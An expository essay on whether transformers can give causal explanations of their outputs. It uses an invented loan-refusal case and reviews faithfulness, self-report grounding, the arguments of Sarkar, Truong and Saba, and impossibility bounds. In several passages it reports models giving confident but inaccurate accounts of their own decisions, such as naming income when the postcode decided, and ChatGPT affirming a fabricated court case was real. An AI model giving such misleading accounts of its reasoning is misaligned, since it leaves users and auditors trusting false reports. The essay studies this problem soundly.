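# Can transformers give causal explanations of their own outputs?

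## What a causal explanation of a transformer's output would be

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next word is; software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. When a user asks such a model why it gave an answer, it produces a reason, usually a sensible one. Researchers disagree about whether that reason can ever be the actual cause. Some hold that the transformer's design rules this out, so every explanation a model writes is made up afterwards. Others think the causes can be found, but only by an analyst with access to the network's internals. A third group wants to build networks in which the explanation is part of the computation. These researchers disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "explanation" and "post-hoc" to mean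 different things.

### The refused loan

In an invented example, a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. An applicant has an income of 42,000, no debts and a postcode in a poor district, and the model outputs "reject". The loan officer types "why?" and gets the reply that the income is too low for the amount requested. A human colleague might have written the same thing. To check this explanation, the officer resubmits the form, changing one field at a time.

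| Income | Postcode | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 42,000 | poor district | reject |
| 90,000 | poor district | reject |
| 42,000 | rich district | approve |
| 90,000 | rich district | approve |

More than doubling the income does not change the decision, but changing the postcode reverses it at either income. An account that names the postcode is therefore a causal explanation, because changing the postcode would have changed the output in the way the account says. The account that names income fails this test, even if every reader finds it more convincing.

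The officer is relying on an idea of cause that philosophers call interventionist, which says roughly that C causes E if changing C in the right way would change E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to show why "in the right way" matters. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the needle predicts the storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. Income may be like the needle. People in poor districts tend to earn less, so low income will go along with rejection in the bank's files even if the model ignores income. Someone who read only the files would conclude that the model's explanation was right.

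The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a factor rather than observing it. In the bank's files, P(reject | income = 42,000) differs from P(reject), but P(reject | do(income = 42,000)) equals P(reject) because setting the income by hand removes its correlation with the district.

An intervention, then, is a deliberate change to an input, or to something inside the network, made to see what follows. It has to be surgical. The encyclopedia gives four conditions, due to Woodward and Hitchcock, which for the officer's edit come to this:

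- the edit alone sets the postcode that the model reads;
- the edit affects the decision only by way of the postcode;
- nothing that prompted the edit also affects the decision by another path;
- every other cause of the decision stays as it was.

The second condition is easy to break with text. If the officer changes the postcode and leaves the old street and city in place, the form contradicts itself, and the model may be responding to the contradiction. Deleting the postcode may be no better. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that a model can only extrapolate if its training data had no such gaps, so its response to the gap is weak evidence of how the postcode normally affects its output.

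Whether one factor causes an output can also depend on other factors. Another bank's model might refuse everyone from the poor district but only people earning under 20,000 from the rich one. Income would then cause refusals only in the rich district.

That last point is about a single case, and claims about single cases need stronger evidence than claims about averages. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about language models on a ladder that Pearl devised. The lowest rung is association, such as whether low income goes along with rejection. The next is intervention, such as whether changing the postcodes on a thousand forms changes the rejection rate. The highest is counterfactual and concerns an alternative outcome for the same instance, such as whether the model would have approved this applicant, on this form, with another postcode. Evidence from a lower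 rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one, and an explanation of one particular output is a claim on the highest rung.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for an edit that someone can write down. Unlike events in a person's life, the model's run can be repeated, so the officer can change the form and see whether the output changes. The difficulty fully remains when the edit must change "the model's estimate of risk" and nobody knows which of the network's numbers represent it.

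### Inside a forward pass

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the standard design. The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At every token position runs one vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

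$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention block has made its addition. Since the blocks only add, the stream at the top equals the original token vector plus the sum of everything the blocks wrote. This is what makes it feasible to ask how much one block contributed to the output.

The network uses the last position's final vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the numbers computed along the way are called activations.

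Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. For each position it computes a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the query as encoding what information a token is looking for, the key as what it offers, and the value as the content it contributes. Attention compares the current position's query only with the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The income and the postcode can affect whether the model outputs "reject" or "approve" only because attention has carried information from their positions to the one where the model produces that word.

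A forward pass produces probabilities, and a separate sampling step then draws the token. Suppose the network gives "reject" a probability of 0.8 and "approve" 0.2, and that with the other postcode "reject" drops to 0.1. The postcode then explains the change in probability, but it explains the printed word "reject" only by having made it likely, since sampling could have drawn "approve" instead. An explanation should therefore specify whether it is about the probability or the word. An investigator who saves the random seed can hold the draw fixed and compare the words produced with each postcode.

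After sampling each token, the software appends it to the text and runs the model at the new position. At every layer, attention at the new position uses the keys and values of all earlier positions, which don't change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes versions of the cache that save memory by sharing keys and values among attention heads, or by storing one compressed vector per token and reconstructing the keys and values from it.

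The cache stores a key and a value for each position in each layer. In the notation of *InfoFlow KV* (2026), these are $k_t = W_K h_t$ and $v_t = W_V h_t$, where $h_t$ is the network's internal vector at position t in that layer. Later positions can therefore use information computed from earlier activations, not only the text. When the officer types "why?", the model produces its reply through new forward passes that can attend to the stored keys and values from the application and the verdict. How much of the decision those passes can recover this way is in dispute.

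### Three meanings of "post-hoc"

People who distrust an explanation often call it post-hoc without elaborating. The word can refer to when the explanation appears, what it derives from, or how somebody obtained it.

An explanation is post-hoc in time if it comes after the output. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) uses "rationalization" for methods that generate a text explanation after the prediction, but calls the term a misnomer because a rationalization, in the dictionary sense, can also be false. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applies "post-hoc" to reasoning that appears before the answer in the text but is written after the network has already determined the answer.

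An explanation is post-hoc in origin if it does not derive from what caused the output. This is the damaging sense of "post-hoc", and "post-hoc rationalisation" should be reserved for it. Such an explanation may still be true. Suppose the bank's model had answered "because of the postcode" only because its training text contained many articles about lenders who discriminate by district. The answer would be correct even though the decision played no part in producing it.

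Finally, an explanation is post-hoc in method if it comes from analysing a model that has already been trained. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses the term this way, and notes that such explanations often don't show how the model works.

The officer's table is post-hoc in both time and method, since it came after the verdict and from experiments on a finished model. It is also a causal explanation, because it shows the results of changing the causes. If the bank instead retrained its model to write a reason before the verdict, the verdict would not have to depend on that reason.

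Some critics reject post-hoc explanations solely because of how they are produced. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) collects their arguments. Babic and colleagues call such explanations "fool's gold", rationalisations that offer only an ersatz understanding. Cynthia Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the model unnecessary. Her argument shows that an explanation must leave things out, but not that what remains is wrong. "The postcode decided it" omits almost everything the network computed and is still true. Critics also charge that any match between an explanation and the model's real reasoning is a matter of luck. This objection is stronger against the methods Hatherley and colleagues mostly discuss, which approximate a system from its past inputs and outputs, much as somebody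 might infer a bank's reasoning from its files.

### Plausible, faithful, grounded

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. People often confuse the two. The income sentence is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst combination in settings such as courts, where a judge acts on the explanation.

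They also warn against measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help people. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights would not reveal the model's reasons. This warning applies to part of the defence by Hatherley and colleagues, who cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system and its highlighted X-rays identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately than the system alone. That result is a good reason to use the highlights, but it is not evidence that they show causes. Hatherley and colleagues also argue, more relevantly, that a doctor who can predict how the output will change when the input changes has some causal understanding of the system.

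Prediction under change is also what the stricter definitions ask for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires a check that can refute the explanation, and recalls that some methods give the same explanation after researchers have randomised the model's weights. Madsen and colleagues state the requirement as an inequality. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the change in a token's logit that the explanation implies for some intervention, and $\Delta$ the change that actually occurs. The explanation agrees with the model if

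$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

for a chosen tolerance ξ. If the income account implies that an income of 90,000 would lower the logit for "reject" by 4, and the rerun lowers it by 0.1, the account misses by 3.9. Madsen and colleagues add that the intervention must be of a kind the model's training prepared it for, which is the trouble with the deleted postcode again.

Faithfulness under this definition is a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued it should be. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". Researchers have not settled on a single test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes current tests as proxies that make different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

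An explanation can also identify the right inputs but misdescribe how the model uses them. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical behaviour may carry out radically different computations. One bank's model might use the postcode to estimate local default rates, while another's uses it to guess the applicant's ethnicity. The officer's table would look the same for both, but a regulator would care a great deal about the difference. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own. Telling the two models apart requires intervening on activations as well as on the form.

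Grounding applies to self-reports, which are a model's outputs about its own states, reasons or behaviour. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) require a self-report to be both accurate and grounded. They call accuracy "faithfulness", a narrower use of the term than Jacovi and Goldberg's. A report is grounded if it arises from the process it describes. The model that cited the postcode because it had processed text about discriminatory lenders gave an accurate but ungrounded report. Comparing the report with the behaviour can't reveal the lack of grounding, because the two match. An investigator has to intervene inside the network to test whether the same internal cause produces both.

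### What an output can be traced to

Causal provenance is a record of what produced an output. It can cover the inputs (which fields of the form mattered), internal states (which activations carried the effect of the postcode to the verdict), or training data (which documents produced the weights that make the network treat postcodes this way). Anders Søgaard, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, draws a related distinction between inference opacity, when experts cannot say why a model gives this output for this input, and training opacity, when they cannot say how the data led to these parameters. A bank could fully resolve inference opacity without resolving training opacity.

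People most easily mistake resemblance for cause when they trace an output to training data. Madsen and colleagues built a system that retrieves training examples whose internal representations are similar to that of the output, and they state that this shows similarity, not causation. Showing that a document influenced the refusal would require knowing what the model would have done if it had been trained without that document, which means retraining the model or approximating the result.

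### Four sources of explanation

The model produced its self-report later, in response to the officer's "why?" The forward passes that generate the report can use the conversation so far, whatever attention retrieves from the cache, and what the model learned in training about why banks turn people down. That training knowledge alone would be enough to produce the sentence about income, even if the decision contributed nothing.

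People can also misidentify the causes of their own choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Nisbett and Wilson, published in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Lipton mentions that admissions officials credited decisions to "leadership" or "originality", which often disguised racial or gender discrimination. These cases show that fluency and confidence are poor evidence of causal accuracy, but not that self-reports are always wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed.

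A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer, so unlike a later self-report, it can help cause that answer. If the bank's model writes that the district has many defaults and then outputs "reject", the pass that produces "reject" attends to that sentence, so the sentence may be one of the causes. It may also have had no effect, if the form alone had already determined the answer. The officer can test this by editing the trace, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether it still outputs "reject".

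An outside analyst is a person or program that experiments on the model, such as the officer with the four forms or a researcher who overwrites activations during a forward pass. The analyst might find a circuit, which is a set of internal components and connections that together carry out an identified computation, or build a simpler causal model and match its parts to parts of the network. This work doesn't depend on what the model can put into words, though the analyst does have to decide what to measure and what to call it.

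The last source is a component built into the network so that the decision has to pass through named quantities, such as "adequate income" or "district", whose values are the explanation. Madsen and colleagues require these quantities to be part of the computation that produces the output. This excludes a text generator added to the network and trained on explanations people wrote, which Jacovi and Goldberg give as a case where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. Madsen and colleagues also don't accept the label "inherently interpretable" without evidence. Researchers once described attention weights that way, and later work cast doubt on it.

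### From a log to an explanation

Anyone who has a transformer's weights can collect complete data on how it computed an output and may still be unable to explain that output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress how unusual it is in science that researchers can know every weight, observe every activation exactly, repeat any run perfectly, and intervene at any point to arbitrary precision, yet still not understand the network. Suppose the loan form is 600 tokens long and the model has 64 layers with residual vectors of 5,000 numbers. Saving the residual stream after each layer gives 192 million numbers. The bank could use the weights and the random seed to replay the refusal exactly, but it still could not tell the applicant why the model refused the loan.

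The dispute is over what turns such a log into an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require that it be compressed in a way that helps someone understand it. A zip file is shorter than the original but no clearer. Madsen and colleagues require two further things, and an explanation can meet one without the other. The few quantities picked out must predict what happens under intervention, and the words attached to them must describe what they encode. A quantity labelled "local default rate" could pass every numerical test while also carrying information about ethnicity, in which case the sentence given to the applicant would mislead even though the arithmetic was right. Anyone who argues that a transformer cannot explain itself has to say whether its architecture prevents it from picking out the right quantities or from putting them into words.

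## The view that transformers cannot explain themselves by design

When the loan officer asked, the bank's model gave the applicant's income as the reason for its output, but the four test forms showed that this was wrong. Better training might produce a model that correctly names the postcode. Some writers think even that explanation would be correct only by coincidence, because a transformer has no way to base its explanation on what caused its output.

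### Sarkar's argument

Advait Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, gives the clearest statement of this view. Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, imagines a model that has produced an output O and, when asked to explain it, replies with a text E. Written out as steps, the argument runs:

1. Producing E is one more run of the model, a series of next-token predictions that aims to satisfy the request.
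2. A real explanation of O would draw on facts about how the model produced O, such as the training data, parameters or activations involved.
3. The model has no access to those facts when it produces E.
4. A text cannot reflect facts that were not available in producing it.
5. So E cannot reflect how the model produced O.

Language models learn to explain from text in which people explain things, and that text contains no record of the model's own activations. The officer could paste in a form that a colleague had refused by hand and ask the model why it refused the form. Models will often give a reason, in the same tone as usual. If a model can give an equally good reason for a decision it didn't make, a good reason is not evidence that its explanation is based on how it decided.

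Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they are exogenous to (outside) the output. Sarkar finds even "post-hoc rationalisation" too generous, since it suggests that the model looked back at what it had done. An exoplanation is only a sample of text in the form of a justification, and it may be right or wrong. Sarkar contrasts it with a "mechanismal" explanation, which represents facts about the mechanism behind a prediction. Examples include LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods for scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the output.

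Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, according to Sarkar. The request for an explanation may change the answer, perhaps for the better, but the explanatory part of the reply still has no grounding in the mechanism. (Reasons that the model writes before its answer can at least influence the answer, which raises different questions.)

### What follows from it

The argument's validity depends on what "reflect" means. The argument is valid if E must derive from the process behind O in order to reflect it. If E only has to match the process, the argument fails, because a text can match facts that played no part in producing it. The model that gave the postcode as the cause after training on articles about discriminatory lenders produced such a text. Sarkar's claim that without access E could not reflect the process "accurately or otherwise" is right only if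 "reflect" means "derive from". The argument is therefore about whether a model's explanations are grounded in the process, and leaves open whether they are true.

An ungrounded explanation can still pass the officer's test. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments with three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on two classification tasks. When the researchers asked the models which words had mattered, the models tended to pick words that people also found important, but those words did not always fully or accurately describe the decision process. The researchers also asked for counterfactuals, slightly altered inputs that would get a different classification. Anyone can check a counterfactual by giving it back to the model. Some were highly faithful, though each one needed checking. An earlier study, cited in *Can Large Language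 Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) by Shiyuan Huang and colleagues, found such counterfactuals often misleading. But a counterfactual that passes the check is a causal explanation, whatever process produced it.

The premise that an explanation is one more run of next-token prediction is an undisputed fact about the architecture, but it doesn't imply that the run starts from nothing. The model uses the same weights that produced the verdict, and attention can reach the keys and values stored while the model processed the form.

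Sarkar's claim that a real explanation must draw on training data, parameters or activations is a definition, and LIME, one of Sarkar's own examples, doesn't fit it. LIME alters the input many times, records the outputs and fits a simple model to the results, without reading any weights or activations. If LIME still counts as explaining the mechanism, it must be because its scores depend on how the model responds to changes in the input, and a self-report could depend on that too. Sarkar acknowledges that Huang and colleagues found that model-written scores for input words performed comparably to LIME.

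The definition of "exoplanation" causes a similar problem. Sarkar defines exoplanations as statements that are not "(and cannot be)" a grounded reflection of the mechanism, and adds that language models produce them when asked to explain themselves. Calling a model's self-explanation an exoplanation therefore assumes that it cannot be grounded in the mechanism, which is the claim the argument is meant to establish.

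The argument then depends on the claim that the facts are inaccessible. Sarkar says what would follow *if* the model could not draw on this information, but gives no separate argument that it can't. The architecture partly supports the claim, since a transformer has no component that lists its weights or the documents that shaped them. But the architecture does provide a channel for information about activations, so how much of that information a model can use depends on what it has learned. Sarkar's evidence concerns what particular models have learned to do. He cites studies in which language models failed to explain their outputs accurately and summarises them with the words "at present", so the "cannot" in the title is a stronger claim than those studies support.

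A later paper, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), makes the stronger claim harder to defend. Li and colleagues trained models to describe what their internal features encode, how their activations affect one another, and which input tokens influenced an output. They used existing interpretability methods to produce the correct answers for training. After tens of thousands of examples, the models had some success answering new questions of these kinds. A model also generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. Li and colleagues attribute part of this success to the model's privileged access to its own internals. The result doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot's explanations of itself are reliable, since these models had special training, and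 any errors in the interpretability methods could have carried over. But the training changed only the weights, so any obstacle in the architecture should have remained.

Much of Sarkar's practical advice still holds. Sarkar recalls New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. Sarkar proposes that a system asked to explain itself should state that it cannot, then give arguments for and against its output, labelled as not being an explanation. This would suit someone who asked for a spreadsheet formula and needs to know what the formula does more than how the network arrived at it. It would be little use to the applicant who was refused a loan, because a fair list of arguments for and against the loan would not reveal that the postcode decided the outcome.

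### Leaving "why" out of the record

Narnaiezzsshaa Truong applies the same idea to auditing in papers posted in 2026 on Zenodo, an open research repository. Rules for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, increasingly require an agent to explain why it took an action. Truong argues that this requirement is structurally impossible to meet because the system has no access to the causal process behind its output. It generates the explanation the same way it generated the action, without retrieving any record of causes. Truong also argues that a company that files such explanations as audit evidence would be worse off than one whose files are missing an explanation, because the explanations would appear to provide accountability but fail under cross-examination.

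Truong proposes a remedy called "Never Why". The record should cover what happened, when, where and by whose authority, and accountable humans should judge intent. Cryptographic signatures would let outsiders verify the record. Truong argues that courts already ask for this kind of evidence, and cites *Mata v. Avianca*, the case of the New York lawyers, among others.

Truong has a commercial interest in this conclusion, as Principal of Soft Armor Labs, an AI governance consultancy. The firm developed the software that Truong presents as proof that such a record can be built.

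Truong's argument depends on Sarkar's claim about access, but Truong drops Sarkar's "if". The argument also has to rule out outside analysis, since an auditor could otherwise get the reasons from a source other than the model. On this point, Truong says that interpretability research has made progress on how models acquire capabilities but has not produced a causal record for each action. This describes the current state of the research, so it can't show that anything is "structurally impossible".

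Even if the model could never explain the refusal, people could still find the cause from the record. The officer found it with four forms. If the bank stored the original form, the exact version of the model and the random seed, an auditor could repeat the experiment years later. A regulator investigating discrimination by district would need the result. A signed list of who did what and when would not provide it, because a signature shows only that nobody has altered an entry. Truong's argument does imply a narrower, sensible rule: a company shouldn't file a model's own explanation as evidence of the cause unless somebody has tested it.

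### The argument from missing semantics

Sarkar allows that other methods can explain a model. Walid Saba, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, thinks no explanation of a neural network is possible, whoever attempts it. He argues this in *New Research Vindicates Fodor and Pylyshyn*, a post on the website of Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. His argument has three premises:

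1. There can be no explanation without semantics.
2. There can be no semantics without invertible compositionality.
3. Composition in deep neural networks is irreversible.

"Semantics" here means that the parts of a computation stand for something. Composition builds a whole from parts, and it is invertible if one can recover the parts from the whole. Saba illustrates this in a later post, *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, with the expression 3 × (5 + 2). A symbolic program has explicit rules for adding and multiplying, and can show how it got 21. A neural network, according to Saba, breaks its input into "microfeatures" that mean nothing on their own, and the original parts are lost. He takes the second and third premises from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks lack the structured representations that thought requires.

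The argument is valid. If explanation needs semantics, and semantics needs invertible composition, then a system without invertible composition can't be explained. The trouble is in the premises, beginning with irreversibility. Saba supports it with a single neuron whose output is 0.87:

$$\max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2) = 0.87.$$

He points out that infinitely many combinations of inputs x and weights w give this result. That is true, but the analyst can read all four numbers and doesn't have to work backwards from 0.87. Suppose they are $w_1 = 0.6$, $x_1 = 1.2$, $w_2 = 0.3$ and $x_2 = 0.5$. The first input then contributed 0.72 and the second 0.15, and setting the first to zero would lower the output to 0.15. The same is true of symbolic programs. The number 21 could also come from 20 + 1, and only the stored expression shows how it was computed.

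Saba partly recognises this in *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, where he writes that symbolic systems keep a "semantic map" of their steps, such as a syntax tree or a computation graph. A neural network also has a computation graph, but its nodes aren't labelled with their meanings.

If irreversibility means that the network loses information about its input, a theorem contradicts it for most language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely leave a transformer in different internal states. Write $r(s;\theta_T)$ for the final vector at the last token of prompt s, after T steps of training. Then, with probability one over the random starting weights,

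$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T).$$

The proof takes any two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. This function is so smooth ("real-analytic") that it must be zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give the two prompts different vectors, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Randomly chosen weights therefore have no chance of falling in the zero set, and gradient descent, the usual training method, can't move them into it. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

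They then recovered prompts exactly, using an algorithm that works from left to right and tries candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activation. It needs the activations at every position. The last vector alone determines the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also treats efficient computation as the remaining difficulty. The theorem assumes smooth components, so it doesn't cover the neuron in Saba's example, which has a sharp corner at zero. Rounding the numbers coarsely can also create collisions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from internal states to output probabilities, and notes that the mathematics assumes real numbers while actual models compute with finite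 precision.

So the network preserves the whole loan form, but this doesn't explain the refusal, because the bank already has the form. The last vector would also preserve the applicant's telephone number, whether or not it affected the decision.

Saba takes the premise that explanation requires semantics from Browne and Swift's *Semantics and explanation* (2020), which compares counterfactual explanations with adversarial examples. In a counterfactual explanation, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. An adversarial example is an input with a tiny, often imperceptible alteration that makes a network misclassify it. Formally the two are the same thing, a small change of input that changes the output, yet only the counterfactual seems to explain anything. Browne and Swift attribute this difference to what the change means.

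This is best read as a reasonable definition of a satisfactory explanation. If adding a stray comma to the form reversed the verdict, the missing comma would be a cause of the refusal, but the applicant would learn little from being told that. The definition leaves open where the meaning has to be, though. "Postcode" means something on a loan form regardless of what the network's units encode, so the officer's table explains the verdict without any theory of hidden layers. Saba objects that such explanations leave the black box closed, which is fair if the question is how the model used the postcode.

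Browne and Swift conclude that researchers must find ways to interpret the hidden layers, but Saba concludes that this is impossible because a hidden unit on its own represents nothing. Yet he grants that a collection of units together usually represents some recognisable feature, such as a cat's whiskers, and his critics' argument requires only that. Without finding a meaning for each neuron, a researcher can look for a pattern of activations that seems to represent "district with many defaults", strengthen or weaken it during a forward pass, and see whether refusals become more or less likely. If they do, and changes to unrelated patterns have no such effect, the researcher has evidence for the label. How many outputs researchers can explain this way depends on what trained networks have learned, but Saba presents his generalisation about trained networks as a fact about their architecture.

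He also says that nobody has ever answered Fodor and Pylyshyn. Philosophers have tried for decades. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) separates four senses of the "systematicity" that Fodor and Pylyshyn found missing in neural networks, and offers a way to defuse the conflict. It also identifies a harder version of the challenge that networks still don't meet.

Saba also infers from the same architectural limits that language models will never plan or do high-level reasoning. This is another reason to doubt his premises, because language models now often finish software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, which requires both. He separately argues that AI can never automate programming because no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, but human programmers have no such procedure either.

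### The same argument applied to people

Sarkar's argument may prove too much in the same way. In an experiment from their 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied it had mattered when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out their reasons from general ideas about why anyone would choose something, much as an onlooker would. The bank's model may have arrived at "income" in much the same way.

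A driver who says "I stopped because the light was red" has usually named a real cause, and doesn't need to know about neurons to be right. An observer could confirm the cause by seeing what the driver does at green. The argument that transformers cannot explain themselves would also rule out the driver's explanation. Explaining an action is one more episode of brain activity, and the speaker has no access to the neurons and synapses that a mechanistic account of the action would refer to. If this meant that the explanation couldn't reflect what produced the action, nobody would ever have explained anything they did.

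Sarkar accepts part of this. Sarkar notes that human explanations rarely mention psychological or neurological detail but still work, because a good explanation can compare cases, describe what would have happened otherwise, or give a justification. Sarkar adds that these "have nothing to do with the causal mechanisms underlying behaviour". On the interventionist account of cause, this is wrong for statements about what would have happened otherwise. A driver who stops at a light and says "I would have driven on at green" is making a claim about what caused them to stop.

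A defender of Sarkar could reply that seeing the light led the driver both to stop and to give the later report, so the report is grounded. The shoppers had no such link between the position of the stockings and what they said, and perhaps transformers never have one. This argument is better than the original because it doesn't rule out every human explanation. But the defender would need evidence that nothing in the network links the cause of an output to the later report. It isn't enough that an explanation is another run of the network, or that the model can't read its own weights, since people are in the same position.

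Truong, by contrast, accepts that human explanations aren't faithful either. Truong calls human cognition "reconstructive, not transparent" and concludes that auditors shouldn't rely on anyone's account of their reasons. This position is consistent, but it fits badly with leaving judgements about intent to accountable humans. If the bank has a manager explain why it refused the loan, and the manager's account is also a reconstruction, the applicant can hold somebody responsible but still doesn't know that the postcode decided it.

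## What an impossibility proof would have to assume

Sarkar, Truong and Saba all claim that some kind of explanation is impossible, but none of them proves a theorem. A proof would be an impossibility bound, a theorem that no explanation of a specified kind can meet specified conditions. Researchers have published several since 2022, some with titles that seem to settle the question.

An explanation can be made impossible by setting strict enough requirements for it. For example, no one-word explanation can list the probability of every token in a model's vocabulary, but that doesn't cast doubt on the loan officer's table. A theorem's importance depends on which explanations it rules out and whether the officer, the applicant or anyone else needed one of them.

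### Eight choices

Anyone trying to prove that a transformer's outputs cannot be explained has to settle these questions first.

1. Who explains? It could be the model in its own words, an outside analyst, or a component built into the network. A bound on the model alone leaves the analyst free to succeed, while a bound on everybody covers the model too.
2. What information does the explainer have? Someone who sees a single refused form can't tell a model that rejects people for their postcode from one that rejects them for their income, since both would have refused it. Letting that person rerun the model on three more forms removes the obstacle.
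3. What counts as a cause? Under the definition in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, which concerns image generators, an image is attributable to a unit of training data if leaving out that unit would have changed the image. If either of two artists' work would have been enough to produce it, the image is attributable to neither. Counting both artists as one unit can make it attributable again.
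4. Does the explanation cover one output or all behaviour? A bound on descriptions of everything the model would do may not restrict an explanation of one refusal.
5. Must it be exact? A rule that matches the model on 99.9% of forms fails an exact standard but would satisfy most users.
6. How short must it be? With no limit on length, the model's code and weights are a perfect description of its behaviour, and a bound on descriptions has nothing to exclude.
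7. How much computing may the explainer use? A form with twenty yes-or-no fields has 1,048,576 versions. With enough computing an analyst can try them all, but an analyst limited to a hundred runs may miss a cause that depends on a combination of fields.
8. Which weights does the claim cover? A network whose weights are all zero gives every token the same probability and explains nothing, so it is trivially true that *some* transformers cannot explain themselves. A claim about every setting of the weights is far stronger, and a single counterexample refutes it. A claim about typical trained weights lies in between. To prove one, a mathematician needs facts about training, as Nikolaou and colleagues did when they showed that different prompts almost surely leave a transformer in different states.

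### A bound on complete descriptions

Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove the most general of the theorems in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They show that an AI that performs well in a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both short enough to read and completely faithful to its behaviour.

They measure performance by perplexity. If the AI assigns probability Q(y | x) to the correct output y on input x, its perplexity is 1/Q(y | x), so lower is better. The base-2 logarithm of the perplexity is 1 bit if the probability was one half, and about 10 bits if it was one in a thousand.

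Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, where C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since no program much shorter than the list will print it.

A completely faithful explanation is a text from which a fixed program, the interpreter, can compute the AI's probability for every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes. Let ℓ be the length of this text in bits. Averaging over inputs X and correct outputs Y, Suzuki and Wang prove that

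$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(Y\mid X)] + \mathbb{E}[\ell + 2\log(\ell+1)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[C(Y\mid X)] + c,$$

where c is a constant that does not depend on the AI. The same inequality holds for each single input and output.

The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. Anyone who has the explanation can compute the AI's probabilities, and a standard coding method can then specify y in about −log Q(y | x) more bits. Together the explanation and the code form a program that prints y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. The logarithmic term covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins.

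Suppose the correct answer to a question has a complexity of 2,000 bits and the AI gave it a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, so the answer's log-perplexity is 300 bits. Ignoring c, the explanation must supply roughly the other 1,700 bits. At 7 bits per character, that is about 240 characters, or about three lines of text.

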